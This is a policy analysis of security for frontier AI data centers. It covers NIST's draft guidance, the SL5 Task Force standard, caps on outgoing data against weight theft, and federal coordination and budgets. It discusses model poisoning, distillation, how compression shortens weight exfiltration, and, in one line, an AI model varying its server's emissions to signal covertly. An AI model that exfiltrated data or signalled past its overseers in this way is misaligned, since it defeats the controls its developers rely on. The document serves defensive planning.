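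An attacker may also tamper with equipment or software before it reaches the data center. Operators buy servers, accelerators and network equipment from a global supply chain in which high demand has shortened development times. Foreign states could build backdoors into this equipment. Attackers have already tampered with AI software. In December 2022, they got a malicious component called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code. Developers also download datasets and trained models because making their own is expensive, and an attacker can poison these too.

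An operator may divide one accelerator among several customers to keep it busy, which adds further risks. A malicious customer could try to escape from its own part of the machine, spy on other customers through side channels, or deliberately strain the power and cooling. Researchers have also shown that Rowhammer, a technique that alters data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, can work on graphics processors and badly reduce a model's accuracy. An attacker could therefore sabotage a model without copying it.

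Multi-tenancy also produces what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Suppose a hospital uses a developer's model on a cloud company's servers. Each of the three has a reason to hide something that another might want to inspect. The hospital wants to keep its patients' records private from the other two. The developer wants to stop the hospital and the cloud company from copying or altering the model's weights. The cloud company has to run software from the other two without knowing for certain that it is safe.

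Insiders are hard to stop in any facility, but an AI data center gives them valuable data and very fast connections for moving it. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders. An agent that maintains software may have an administrator's access, and it can act without a person reviewing each step. In its January outline, NIST advises organizations to give such agents their own identities and only the permissions they need, as they would for employees.

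Training a large model across several sites brings another risk. Companies do this when one site cannot supply enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train a model together. An attacker who gains access to such a connection could intercept or alter traffic. Physical security at each building would not protect the cables between them.

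An attacker can imitate a model without breaking in or touching its weights. In a distillation attack, someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Each question may look like ordinary use, but the data center can help by recording requests at the AI gateway and looking for suspicious patterns. Sabotage can also be hard to recognize, because defective chips sometimes produce wrong results without warning. Operators already need to catch these errors, but they might mistake deliberate tampering for another faulty chip.

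### What NIST recommends

Guo and Tomlinson offer six groups of recommendations, which they do not present as complete. Most are sensible, but none is specific enough for an assessor to decide whether a data center meets it.

| Recommendation | Main proposals | What an assessor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the access zone | Record requests and answers; screen prompts; provide enough capacity for heavy use | How long to keep the records, and what counts as suspicious |
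| Monitor and record activity | Track who uses data and models, and look for unusual patterns | Which events to record, and how quickly to respond |
| Combine zero trust with trusted hardware | Check every request, even from inside; verify software at startup; encrypt data during processing | Which equipment needs these protections |
| Require human approval | Have a person approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service | Which actions are critical, and how many people must approve them |
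| Tolerate faults | Use spare hardware, checkpoints and methods that redo only the lost work | How to protect the checkpoints |
| Design for security and verification | Plan for security, testing and continuous checks from the start | Which tests the design must pass |

The missing details affect how much protection the recommendations give. Guo and Tomlinson write that operators should "rigorously" monitor and secure the AI gateway. One company could follow NIST's advice with a full-time team that reviews alerts within minutes, and another with a monthly look at the logs. The overlay for supercomputers is more precise because it attaches its guidance to numbered controls, many of which require an organization to fill in its own figures.

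Some of the recommendations also conflict. Confidential computing, one of the hardware protections in the draft, keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, so that even the data center's operator cannot read it. This could largely solve the hospital's problem in the example above. But the operator is also supposed to record requests and answers and detect malicious code from its customers, and the encryption would hide some of the data it needs to do so. A standard would have to decide who does the monitoring when data is encrypted this way. Guo and Tomlinson say only that companies can find the right balance between security, privacy and performance.

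Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that the draft treats security as a responsibility operators share with users and model owners, but puts more of it on operators. That could leave gaps where the operator rents out servers and controls neither the model nor the building. The law firm also expects that NIST's final text may become part of government contracts, in which case vague wording would matter to both the government and its contractors.

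Another weakness is that the recommendations are not matched to how capable an attacker is. Guo and Tomlinson mention spies and state-sponsored groups, but a reader cannot tell which measures would stop an ordinary criminal and which a foreign intelligence service. A company could adopt all six groups of recommendations and still not know which of RAND's security levels it had reached.

The draft is still useful as preparation for a standard. It gives operators, developers and officials a shared description of the computing environment and identifies threats that a general standard could easily miss. It is probably most useful to a facility that serves the public or many customers, because much of it concerns gateways, prompts and shared equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation's survey is a better guide for a company that owns a data center and uses it only for training, but neither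 document contains requirements detailed enough for such a company to build to.

### What the draft leaves out, and what has happened since

The draft's limits are clearest in its treatment of supply chains and insiders. Guo and Tomlinson describe both as serious threats, but leave measures such as background checks and inspecting equipment on arrival to the companion initiative on the rest of the facility. A company that followed every recommendation in the draft could still lose its weights to a technician with a key to the server room, or lose weeks of training to an attack on the chillers.

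Comments on the draft were due by September 25, 2026. As of early December, no revised draft, companion document, or comments from companies or outside experts appear to be public. The comments may still be released, since the public can request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

A workshop on July 22 and 23, just before the draft appeared, is the best indication of what the companion may cover. NIST's computer security staff and its AI center organized it with the Defense Department's supercomputing program. The announcement, NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, lists supply chains, operational technology, construction, power, and physical and personnel security among the topics. These closely match the draft's omissions, but the announcement gives no date for any document about them.

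Operators can use NIST's more general publications in the meantime. In September 2026, NIST released a new draft of SP 800-82 for comment until November 30. The draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), announces a longer treatment of building automation, which can include the computers that control cooling, but NIST does not describe it as the companion to the AI data center draft. SP 800-161 covers supply chains, and SP 800-53 includes controls for buildings and staff. NIST has not tailored any of these publications to AI data centers.

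## What would it take to stop the most capable state attackers?

NIST has not yet written an overlay for AI data centers, but a group outside the government has drafted part of one for SL5, the top level on RAND's security scale. Some of the draft's requirements follow long-standing practice at intelligence agencies. Others depend on features that commercial accelerators lacked when the draft appeared, or on background checks that private companies cannot fully carry out.

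### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 at a nonprofit think tank, wants US developers to be able to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make that possible by 2028 or 2029. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data center providers contributed to the technical work. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though they do not necessarily endorse everything in the document. The standard is still a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and companies do not have to follow it.

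The attacker in the draft's threat model is equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. The draft's main user is an AI company that has almost fully automated its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get a growing share of a model's value from internal research rather than from selling access. That would make isolation more affordable, but a company that still depended on selling its best model to the public would find the draft much harder to follow. Each company decides which of its models need SL5 protection.

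The target date may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, so a company that already uses NIST's catalogue can see what SL5 would add. The web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (SL5 Task Force, 2026), lists 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's 20 families. Eleven protect systems and communications, and nine cover the supply chain. Many entries fill in details that NIST left blank. For example, NIST's control PE-3(8) lets an organization choose where to install entrances with two interlocking doors, and the draft requires them at every entrance and exit of a protected area.

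These 43 controls are only the ones that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues started with buildings, hardware and staff because a company cannot add them quickly in an emergency. A chip's security features, for example, have to be in the design before manufacturing begins. The full version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

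### Buildings, networks, chips and people

Any room from which someone could reach protected information is a Red Zone. The company builds it to ICD 705, the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm, or 15 if all the sensitive material is in approved containers. The company's own security chief decides whether the building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, since self-certification may give less assurance than a government inspection.

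The network inside the Red Zones has no connection to the internet. Smaller Weight Enclaves within it hold the computers with direct access to the weights. Each enclave is contained in one building and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers cannot run commands interactively there. They can experiment more freely on the rest of the isolated network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined machines. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

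The hardware controls are designed for a server that an attacker may already have taken over. In an ordinary server, the main processor can usually read the accelerator's memory. Under the draft, data reaches the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the main processor from its memory before decrypting anything. It computes the result, encrypts it, and only then restores access. It also encrypts what it sends to other accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this because they rely on a protected part of the main processor to isolate their memory.

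Employees fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Important operations on the weights need approval from two people, which a company can enforce by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person has all of it. Everyone fills in a form modeled on the government's questionnaire for security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. But it can check the answers only against sources private employers may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this screening is enough against a foreign intelligence service and say companies may need the government's help.

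### Limiting outgoing data

The draft's most distinctive safeguard is a cap on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. This works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. The cap is in hardware, so an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses an earlier version of this idea, which Greenblatt proposed in 2024.

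Sending one terabyte (eight trillion bits) takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights. Preliminary work cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* found that a thief could probably reduce each weight to about one bit and repair some of the damage by retraining the stolen copy. This would shrink a one-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight to about 62.5 gigabytes.

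| Speed available to the thief | Full model (1 terabyte) | Compressed copy (62.5 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 19 months |

The last row is for a thief who uses only 1% of a one-megabit connection to avoid slowing legitimate traffic and being noticed. An attacker willing to spend years could wait even 19 months, so the cap works best with close monitoring and frequent replacement of models. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set its own cap according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends limiting uploads to the minimum that legitimate users need.

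That minimum depends heavily on who the users are. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 English words a second, enough for roughly 5,000 people reading continuously. That might be enough for a company's own researchers, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. Compressing the answers would help, since text usually compresses better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests reducing the data further by having a powerful model send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text. Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

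A cap would also disrupt training across several sites, because the sites constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that, for some kinds of training, companies could carry encrypted drives between buildings once a day, but they acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules.

The cap doesn't stop a thief who doesn't use the network. An insider could carry out a one-terabyte drive in a pocket or steal a server's storage, and carrying drives between buildings would create more chances to do so. Guarding against this kind of theft requires encryption, searches and the two-person rule.

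Small secrets can also get past the cap. A 100-kilobyte file describing a new training method would leave in less than a second at one megabit per second, and some secrets are just a couple of lines of code (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways for these secrets to leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a competitor could gain a lot from a few stolen pages. The main defense is to divide up information so that few people know all of it, but this makes it harder for researchers to build on each other's work.

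Limiting outgoing data also does not stop sabotage through incoming data. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that incoming traffic is much harder to restrict because training needs large amounts of outside data. The draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it for poisoned examples before using it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker.

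### Leaking signals and altered chips

An operator can stop a side-channel attack by blocking the signals a machine gives off or by making them reveal less. The draft relies mainly on blocking. Metal shielding around the Red Zone contains radio emissions, and equipment on the power supply smooths out patterns that a spy could read from the electrical lines. Racks that process the most sensitive models get their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies. The shielded racks also guard against an AI model that deliberately varies its server's emissions to send a message.

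Intelligence agencies have long used this kind of shielding, so the principle is well established. How much of it an AI data center needs is less clear. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a weaker specification for the racks would be enough, and whether separate Red Zones can safely share power and cooling.

To guard against tampering, each accelerator leaves the factory with a secret key that proves its identity. It accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it keeps a signed record of the software it started with, so another machine can check that record before sending data to the accelerator. Sensors can detect someone opening the chip and erase its secrets. Operators also inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery.

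Testing a random sample of chips is unlikely to catch a targeted attack. Suppose a foreign agency alters 10 accelerators in a delivery of 100,000, and the operator tests 1,000 at random. Even if the test never misses an altered chip, the operator has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one. An attacker who changes the chip's design could put the same backdoor in every chip, and that backdoor might bypass all the other protections.

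Several of the remaining problems still need research:

- **Computing without exposing the weights.** A chip has to decrypt weights to use them, which makes its computing cores a target. Homomorphic encryption would let it calculate with encrypted numbers, but Anthropic considers the method too immature for running large models.
- **Preventing harmful combinations of approved code.** A compromised server might run several harmless operations in an order that gradually leaks the weights. Researchers have built a system that makes a chip check the order, but commercial accelerators lacked this protection when the draft appeared.
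- **Building dedicated hardware for weights.** *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes devices that would keep weights secure even where today's protected processors are not strong enough.
- **Securing long-distance links.** Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even two encryption devices in a row can keep out the best state attackers.

SL5 looks more achievable for a data center that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design that divides the system into separate parts and connects some of them with data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the RAND researchers as saying that "no fundamental research breakthroughs are required" and that existing computing hardware is good enough. This does not settle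 whether SL5 is possible for training, which needs much more outside data and frequent code changes. RAND's confidence also rests on a design, so a working facility that withstood attacks from skilled testers would be much stronger evidence.

### What high security costs

According to Fist and colleagues, RAND estimates that a small secure data center for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million, and one large enough for a big organization would cost $277 million to $345 million. These appear to be prices for whole facilities, so the share spent on security is unclear. The estimates also don't cover the much larger facilities that train frontier models.

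Delaying a data center's opening may cost more than shielding and guards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late, for any reason, would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the cost rose in proportion to the length of the delay, a security requirement that held up the opening by three months would cost at least $125 million. A company that planned for the requirement from the start could avoid much of that cost.

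Encryption inside the chips seems to slow them down relatively little. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports 98% of normal performance with the company's confidential computing turned on. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the loss would equal the work of 2,000. But Nvidia has an interest in reporting a small loss, and its protections do not cover physical attacks, so the stronger protections that SL5 needs could slow the chips down more.

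The burden on research is harder to measure and could be the largest. The Apollo Research essay describes people waiting for approval to run experiments, losing access to the newest models, and seeing fewer results from other teams. Safety research may suffer particularly badly, because much of it involves testing the most capable models in many ways. The SL5 Task Force has not published a measurement of this slowdown. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for prospective research fellows, lists measuring researchers' productivity on isolated networks as a project still to do, and describes plans to build a prototype data center with frontier developers.

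Staff vetting could make companies lose staff as well as time. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US security clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff were not US citizens. A rule that admitted only cleared Americans would exclude many of the people who build the models. The draft's private vetting avoids this, but the draft leaves open how to screen foreign staff to the same standard and how much monitoring California and Illinois law allows.

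SL5 would also make companies more dependent on a few suppliers. The draft tells buyers to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is still in design, which only the largest customers are likely to manage. Companies can buy network encryption devices from two manufacturers but cannot easily find a second source for the most advanced accelerators. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that most AI chip fabrication and packaging takes place in Taiwan and that moving supply chains to the United States would take years. Only government agencies and their contractors can use the government's trusted chip suppliers and its strongest encryption devices.

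### A requirement, an option or a government project

The case for a requirement is that companies will not accept these costs if their rivals can avoid them. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* proposes that the federal government help developers get energy and permits for very large AI clusters, and demand strong security in return. The time companies saved on construction would offset what they lost on security. In 2025, Thiergart similarly suggested rewarding strong security with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

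Requiring full SL5 now would be premature, however. Fist and colleagues write that no commercial AI data center is close to it, so a strict rule would act as a ban until somebody built one that met it. An assessor would also have little to check, since the draft leaves out important figures such as the limit on outgoing data. Experts also disagree about what SL5 takes. The Apollo Research essay quotes RAND's finding that some specialists thought its SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Another proposal, from the Institute for Progress, would require existing standards such as FedRAMP's high level for the most advanced facilities and have the government help directly with the threats those standards miss.

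The SL5 Task Force prefers to prepare SL5 now and decide later whether to use it. Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, takes the same view but gives the government a much larger role. Agencies would spend two to three years developing secure hardware, software and vetting methods that companies could adopt voluntarily or that the government could later require. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers do not have.

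Nevo would have the government build the facilities in stages, starting with a feasibility study and then small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. The pilot sites could house a model found after training to be dangerous. Full-scale data centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Fist and colleagues, writing for the same think tank in August 2026, made a more modest proposal. They recommend agreed guidelines and a prototype at SL4 or SL5 in a government facility, perhaps with hardware donated by companies.

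The option to switch to SL5 later is useful only if someone uses it in time. If the switch took a company six months, its model weights would be exposed throughout, and a thief with a fast connection could copy them in a day. The company could not get the stolen copy back. Keeping the option open is also expensive, because the buildings and chips have to be ready before anyone knows whether they will be needed. If the decision belongs to the company, it has the same reasons to delay that it has to underspend on security.

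Supporters of a government project argue that companies cannot stop the most capable state attackers alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* judges that developers' security is far from adequate against attacks that hostile states prioritize, and that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast is incompatible with what superintelligence needs. The Apollo Research essay argues that rivals could probably build a comparable system within a year of the first company, so perfect security at one company would not keep the technology from spreading. The author expects that only strong government intervention could prevent that.

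A government project could use official clearances, classified intelligence and the government's own encryption devices. But it would still need many of the same foreign researchers and have to buy chips from the same factories. *America's Superintelligence Project* accepts that a national project built with today's supply chain could contain Chinese backdoors. A pilot site for running models looks like the best first step, since it would cost tens of millions of dollars rather than tens of billions and would test RAND's design before the government required anyone to copy it.

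## How could NIST lead a joint effort with industry and other agencies?

A standard has to work for facilities with different owners, tenants and suppliers, while a pilot site would test only one design. NIST does not have all the knowledge it needs to write such a standard. Cloud companies know how the networks run, chip makers know what is inside the accelerators, and NSA knows how foreign agencies break in. IAPS has proposed that NIST bring these groups together.

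### The IAPS proposal

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote IAPS's report on data center security with input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They make four recommendations to Western governments, with suggestions for how the United States could carry them out:

- **Write a security standard for AI data centers.** NIST's Computer Security Division, part of its Information Technology Laboratory, would do this with CAISSI, the Defense Department, Homeland Security, NSA's AI security center and industry.
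- **Pay for neglected research.** DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would hire two program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains.
- **Share information about incidents and near misses.** Homeland Security would make sure that the CIRCIA reporting rule covers relevant AI data centers or set up a voluntary scheme, and government contracts would require reports.
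- **Move supply chains out of China.** The Commerce Department would map where components come from, then use its rules on foreign technology and its export licenses to discourage Chinese sourcing.

The standard would come in phases, starting with a baseline of the best current practices. Later levels would add protection against state attackers. This order makes sense because companies can agree fairly quickly on practices some of them already follow, while the higher levels depend on unfinished research. However, if work stopped at the baseline, a company could advertise that it meets "the NIST standard" even though a foreign intelligence service could still get in. Labeling each level with the attackers it is meant to stop, as RAND does, would make it harder to mislead people this way.

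### What the AI Action Plan called for

The Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, included the first of these recommendations in a different form. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the passage, which names the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST as joint leads, with help from CAISI, industry and federally funded research centers. The plan also called for more agencies to use classified computing facilities for AI.

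IAPS wants NIST to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The Action Plan, however, put the task under a heading about data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, and listed NIST last among the leaders. In its reaction to the plan, IAPS also described the recommendation as being about "military usage". A standard written only for those facilities might never apply to the commercial data centers where companies train frontier models.

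AGORA's archived copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), shows that the other tasks overlap only partly with the IAPS recommendations.

| IAPS recommendation | Nearest task in the Action Plan | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Standards for high-security AI data centers | Military and intelligence use |
| Research on hardware security | A DARPA program on understanding and controlling AI models and making them harder to manipulate | Concerns models more than chips and buildings |
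| Sharing incidents and near misses | A center, led by Homeland Security, for sharing information about threats to AI | No duty on companies to report |
| Supply chains outside China | Keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | No detailed mapping of components |

In practice, NIST has taken the lead on the standard. It organized the July 2026 workshop with the Defense Department's supercomputing program, and an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks. Guo and Tomlinson cite the Action Plan as a reason for their draft but do not limit their analysis to military or classified facilities. So far the work looks more like IAPS's proposal than the White House's plan, but it has started slowly, with only a draft analysis after a year.

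### How NIST makes a document

NIST usually begins by asking what people need, through a workshop or a written request for information. Its staff then write a draft and publish it for comment, normally for a month or two. Anyone can comment, including foreign companies and private individuals. NIST revises the text, publishes another draft if the changes are large, and sends the final version to its editorial review board for approval.

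NIST announced the July workshop for the AI data center draft in May 2026 and held it online. The workshop ended four days before the draft appeared, so the discussion is unlikely to have changed the text much. The 60-day comment period gave companies a better chance to influence it.

NIST also asked companies to disclose any patents needed to follow the guidance. NIST can require a patent holder to promise licenses on reasonable terms, or free of charge, and to bind any buyer of the patent to the same promise. For example, one chip maker could hold the patent on the only practical way to meet a data center standard's rule about encrypted memory. Without such a promise, it could charge its competitors whatever it liked once government contracts included the rule.

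NIST can hand its work to a standards developing organization to become a consensus standard. It is testing a faster way to do this for AI in its "zero drafts" pilot. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes and revises a full draft, and then submits it as a proposed standard, so the standards organization starts from an advanced text. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of NIST slides by Dunietz, shows outside groups contributing at each stage.

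The pilot has not been especially quick. NIST launched it in March 2025, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025). The first full draft, on public documentation of AI models and datasets, came out about 16 months later, with comments due by September 16, 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The pilot's other topic is testing and evaluation. If NIST extends the pilot, it may return to topics it passed over, and it could add data center security then.

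Transferring the guidelines to an international standards organization would make them easier to use in foreign data centers, and the organization would take over updating them. But NIST would no longer decide the wording alone, because a consensus body needs its members to agree. Suppose four large cloud companies check their administrators' access every 90 days and independent experts recommend doing it weekly. NIST could choose weekly checks in its own guidelines, but a committee where the four companies and their suppliers hold many of the seats would probably choose 90 days. It would be safer for NIST to settle the demanding requirements itself and then offer the text to a standards organization.

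### Two precedents

The Cybersecurity Framework shows how fast NIST can work when a president sets a deadline. On February 12, 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to lead development of a voluntary framework for critical infrastructure and to finish it within a year. NIST issued a request for information two weeks later, held five workshops around the country, and released a preliminary version that October. More than 3,000 people and organizations contributed. NIST published the final version on February 12, 2014.

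| Step | Cybersecurity Framework | AI data center security |
|---|---|---|
| White House calls for the work | February 12, 2013, with a one-year deadline | July 23, 2025, with no deadline |
| Main public consultation begins | February 2013 | July 2026 |
| First draft | October 2013 | July 2026, analysis only |
| Final text | February 12, 2014 | None by early December 2026 |

NIST did not need new technical research for the framework because it organized existing standards around results that companies should achieve and let them choose the safeguards. That made agreement easier and allowed companies of every size to use the framework. NIST could probably write a baseline for AI data centers the same way in about a year, since it would also collect existing practice. The higher levels would take longer because they need precise requirements and hardware that is not yet on sale. The AI data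 center standards would also need more frequent updates than the framework. NIST made modest revisions to the framework in 2018 and did not publish version 2.0 until 2024, and AI hardware goes through several generations in that time.

The supercomputing overlay is closer in subject to AI data centers. NIST developed it with other agencies, national laboratories, companies and universities, largely through a working group on supercomputer security. Many members ran supercomputers, so they could tell NIST when a safeguard would slow the machine too much, and they would have to work with the result. Guo and Tomlinson write that the overlay "has been well-received" by supercomputer operators, though Guo helped write it.

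The same community is now helping with AI data centers. Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Rickey Gregg of the Defense Department's supercomputing program and Erik Deumens of the University of Florida helped write NIST's 2024 analysis of supercomputer security, and all three led discussions at the July workshop. Their experience is valuable, but national laboratories and universities have less to lose than AI companies from describing their defenses to one another. Frontier developers compete for customers and staff, and a description of how one of them protects its model weights could help both rivals and thieves.

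### Who would have to take part

NIST's (2026) workshop agenda lists speakers and session leaders. Other organizations may have joined the online audience, but the agenda gives a good idea of who was shaping the discussion.

| Group | What it knows | What it probably wants | On the July agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operators | How shared servers, networks and administrators' accounts work in practice | Rules that suit existing buildings and satisfy many customers at once | AWS |
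| AI developers | Where weights and checkpoints are kept, and who needs them | Protection that slows research as little as possible | Not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta |
| Chip and server makers | What accelerators and firmware can do | Long notice of new requirements, and secrecy for their designs | Qualcomm and HPE, but not Nvidia |
| Utilities | How to protect the power supply | Clear limits on their responsibility | None |
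| Assessors | Which requirements two inspectors would judge the same way | Wording they can test | None listed as such |
| Insurers | What breaches and outages cost | Evidence that safeguards reduce claims | None |
| Independent researchers | How attackers get around safeguards | Access to hardware, and freedom to publish | RAND, the SL5 Task Force and universities |

The absence of the leading AI developers is the most serious gap. They know best how a safeguard would affect a training run, and they would have to pay for much of the safeguard. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 Task Force's draft, so at least some developers are willing to take part in this kind of work. NIST runs an AI consortium whose members have included most of the major developers, and the Action Plan told the Commerce Department to convene it for work on AI measurement. NIST could use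 the consortium to bring developers into the data center project.

Utilities are easy to overlook, but a saboteur might find the substation that powers a data center easier to reach than its servers. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), a think tank paper, recommends a coordination mechanism across sectors and agencies to deal with such dependencies. Insurers and assessors can join later, but before the text is final. An insurer could say which safeguards it would reward with lower premiums, and an assessor could identify requirements that are impossible to audit, such as "monitor rigorously."

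Independent researchers need to examine accelerators for side-channel weaknesses, but chip makers want to keep the designs private. NIST has dealt with a similar problem in encryption by having laboratories test commercial products and reviewing the results, so buyers don't have to inspect the products themselves. A data center standard could let approved laboratories test accelerators under confidentiality agreements and publish only which ones passed.

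### Is NIST the right leader?

NIST's main advantage is that companies are used to working with it. It cannot fine them, so their engineers can discuss weaknesses with less fear of a penalty. Its open process lets small companies and outside researchers object before a document is final. It also has the technical experience, having written the control catalogue, the supercomputing overlay and widely used encryption standards.

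This trust has limits. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that NSA had weakened a random-number generator in a NIST standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. This history makes a joint effort awkward, because NSA knows the most about how foreign states attack, and NIST needs that knowledge to write the higher levels.

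NSA could propose requirements, and NIST could publish a technical reason for each one that outsiders can check. For example, if NSA knew from secret sources that a foreign agency was tampering with a certain kind of network cable, the standard could require operators to inspect all such cables. NIST could justify the rule with public research on cable tampering, without mentioning the foreign agency. Where no public reason exists, the requirement could go into a classified supplement for government facilities. Private operators without cleared staff would then miss some protections, but they would have little reason to spend money on a requirement whose justification they couldn't see.

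Large companies could also gain too much influence. They can assign full-time staff to attend workshops and write comments, while a small data center operator may not notice the comment period. The IAPS plan is somewhat exposed to this risk because it would draw its baseline from current practice, and the biggest companies have the most practice to offer. They could get their existing practices accepted as "best practice" and block anything expensive. NIST could reduce the risk by publishing every comment with its response, and by paying independent testers to check whether the proposed baseline stops the attacks it targets.

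NIST should probably write the data center standard but leave the inspections to third-party assessors, because even its routine work is slow. Its last 30 validations of encryption products took an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The agency had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and the program's manager said it had done so despite losing staff. But a company that had to wait a year for NIST to inspect each new building might reasonably ignore the standard.

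### Staff and money

NIST has lost many of the people who would do this work. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that the agency had lost more than 700 positions in about a year. The Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. The Computer Security Division, which would lead under the IAPS plan, had 95 federal employees and 65 contractors and guest researchers in February 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its chief and several other senior people then left.

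For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress for more money for AI and less for cybersecurity. The table combines figures from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratory programs | $843.9 million | $729.2 million |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | $88.0 million, 199 positions | $85.0 million, 199 positions |
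| AI | $56.0 million, 93 positions | $73.0 million, 127 positions |
| CAISSI's part of the AI budget | About $10 million to $11 million | $27 million to $28 million |

The House's version of the budget in June gave the laboratory programs slightly less than the administration had requested, $725.4 million.

Even the larger budget for CAISI would not do much for data center security. NIST wants to spend the increase on testing AI models and publishing evaluations of them, and it would measure success by the number of reports it publishes, with a target of eight in 2027 instead of four. One of the 34 new positions is for an "AI Standards Architect", and most of the rest are for research scientists, engineers and other technical staff.

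The federal government could afford a team for the data center standard. NIST spends about $440,000 per cybersecurity position, including equipment and contracts, so 20 people would cost about $9 million a year. That is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on data centers, but it is roughly CAISI's entire budget. If NIST had to move the 20 people from existing cybersecurity work, that work would lose a tenth of its positions.

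### Political control

A president can redirect NIST's work. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. Locks and encryption are less divisive, but a data center standard would also have to cover foreign employees and Chinese components, which are more likely to draw political pressure.

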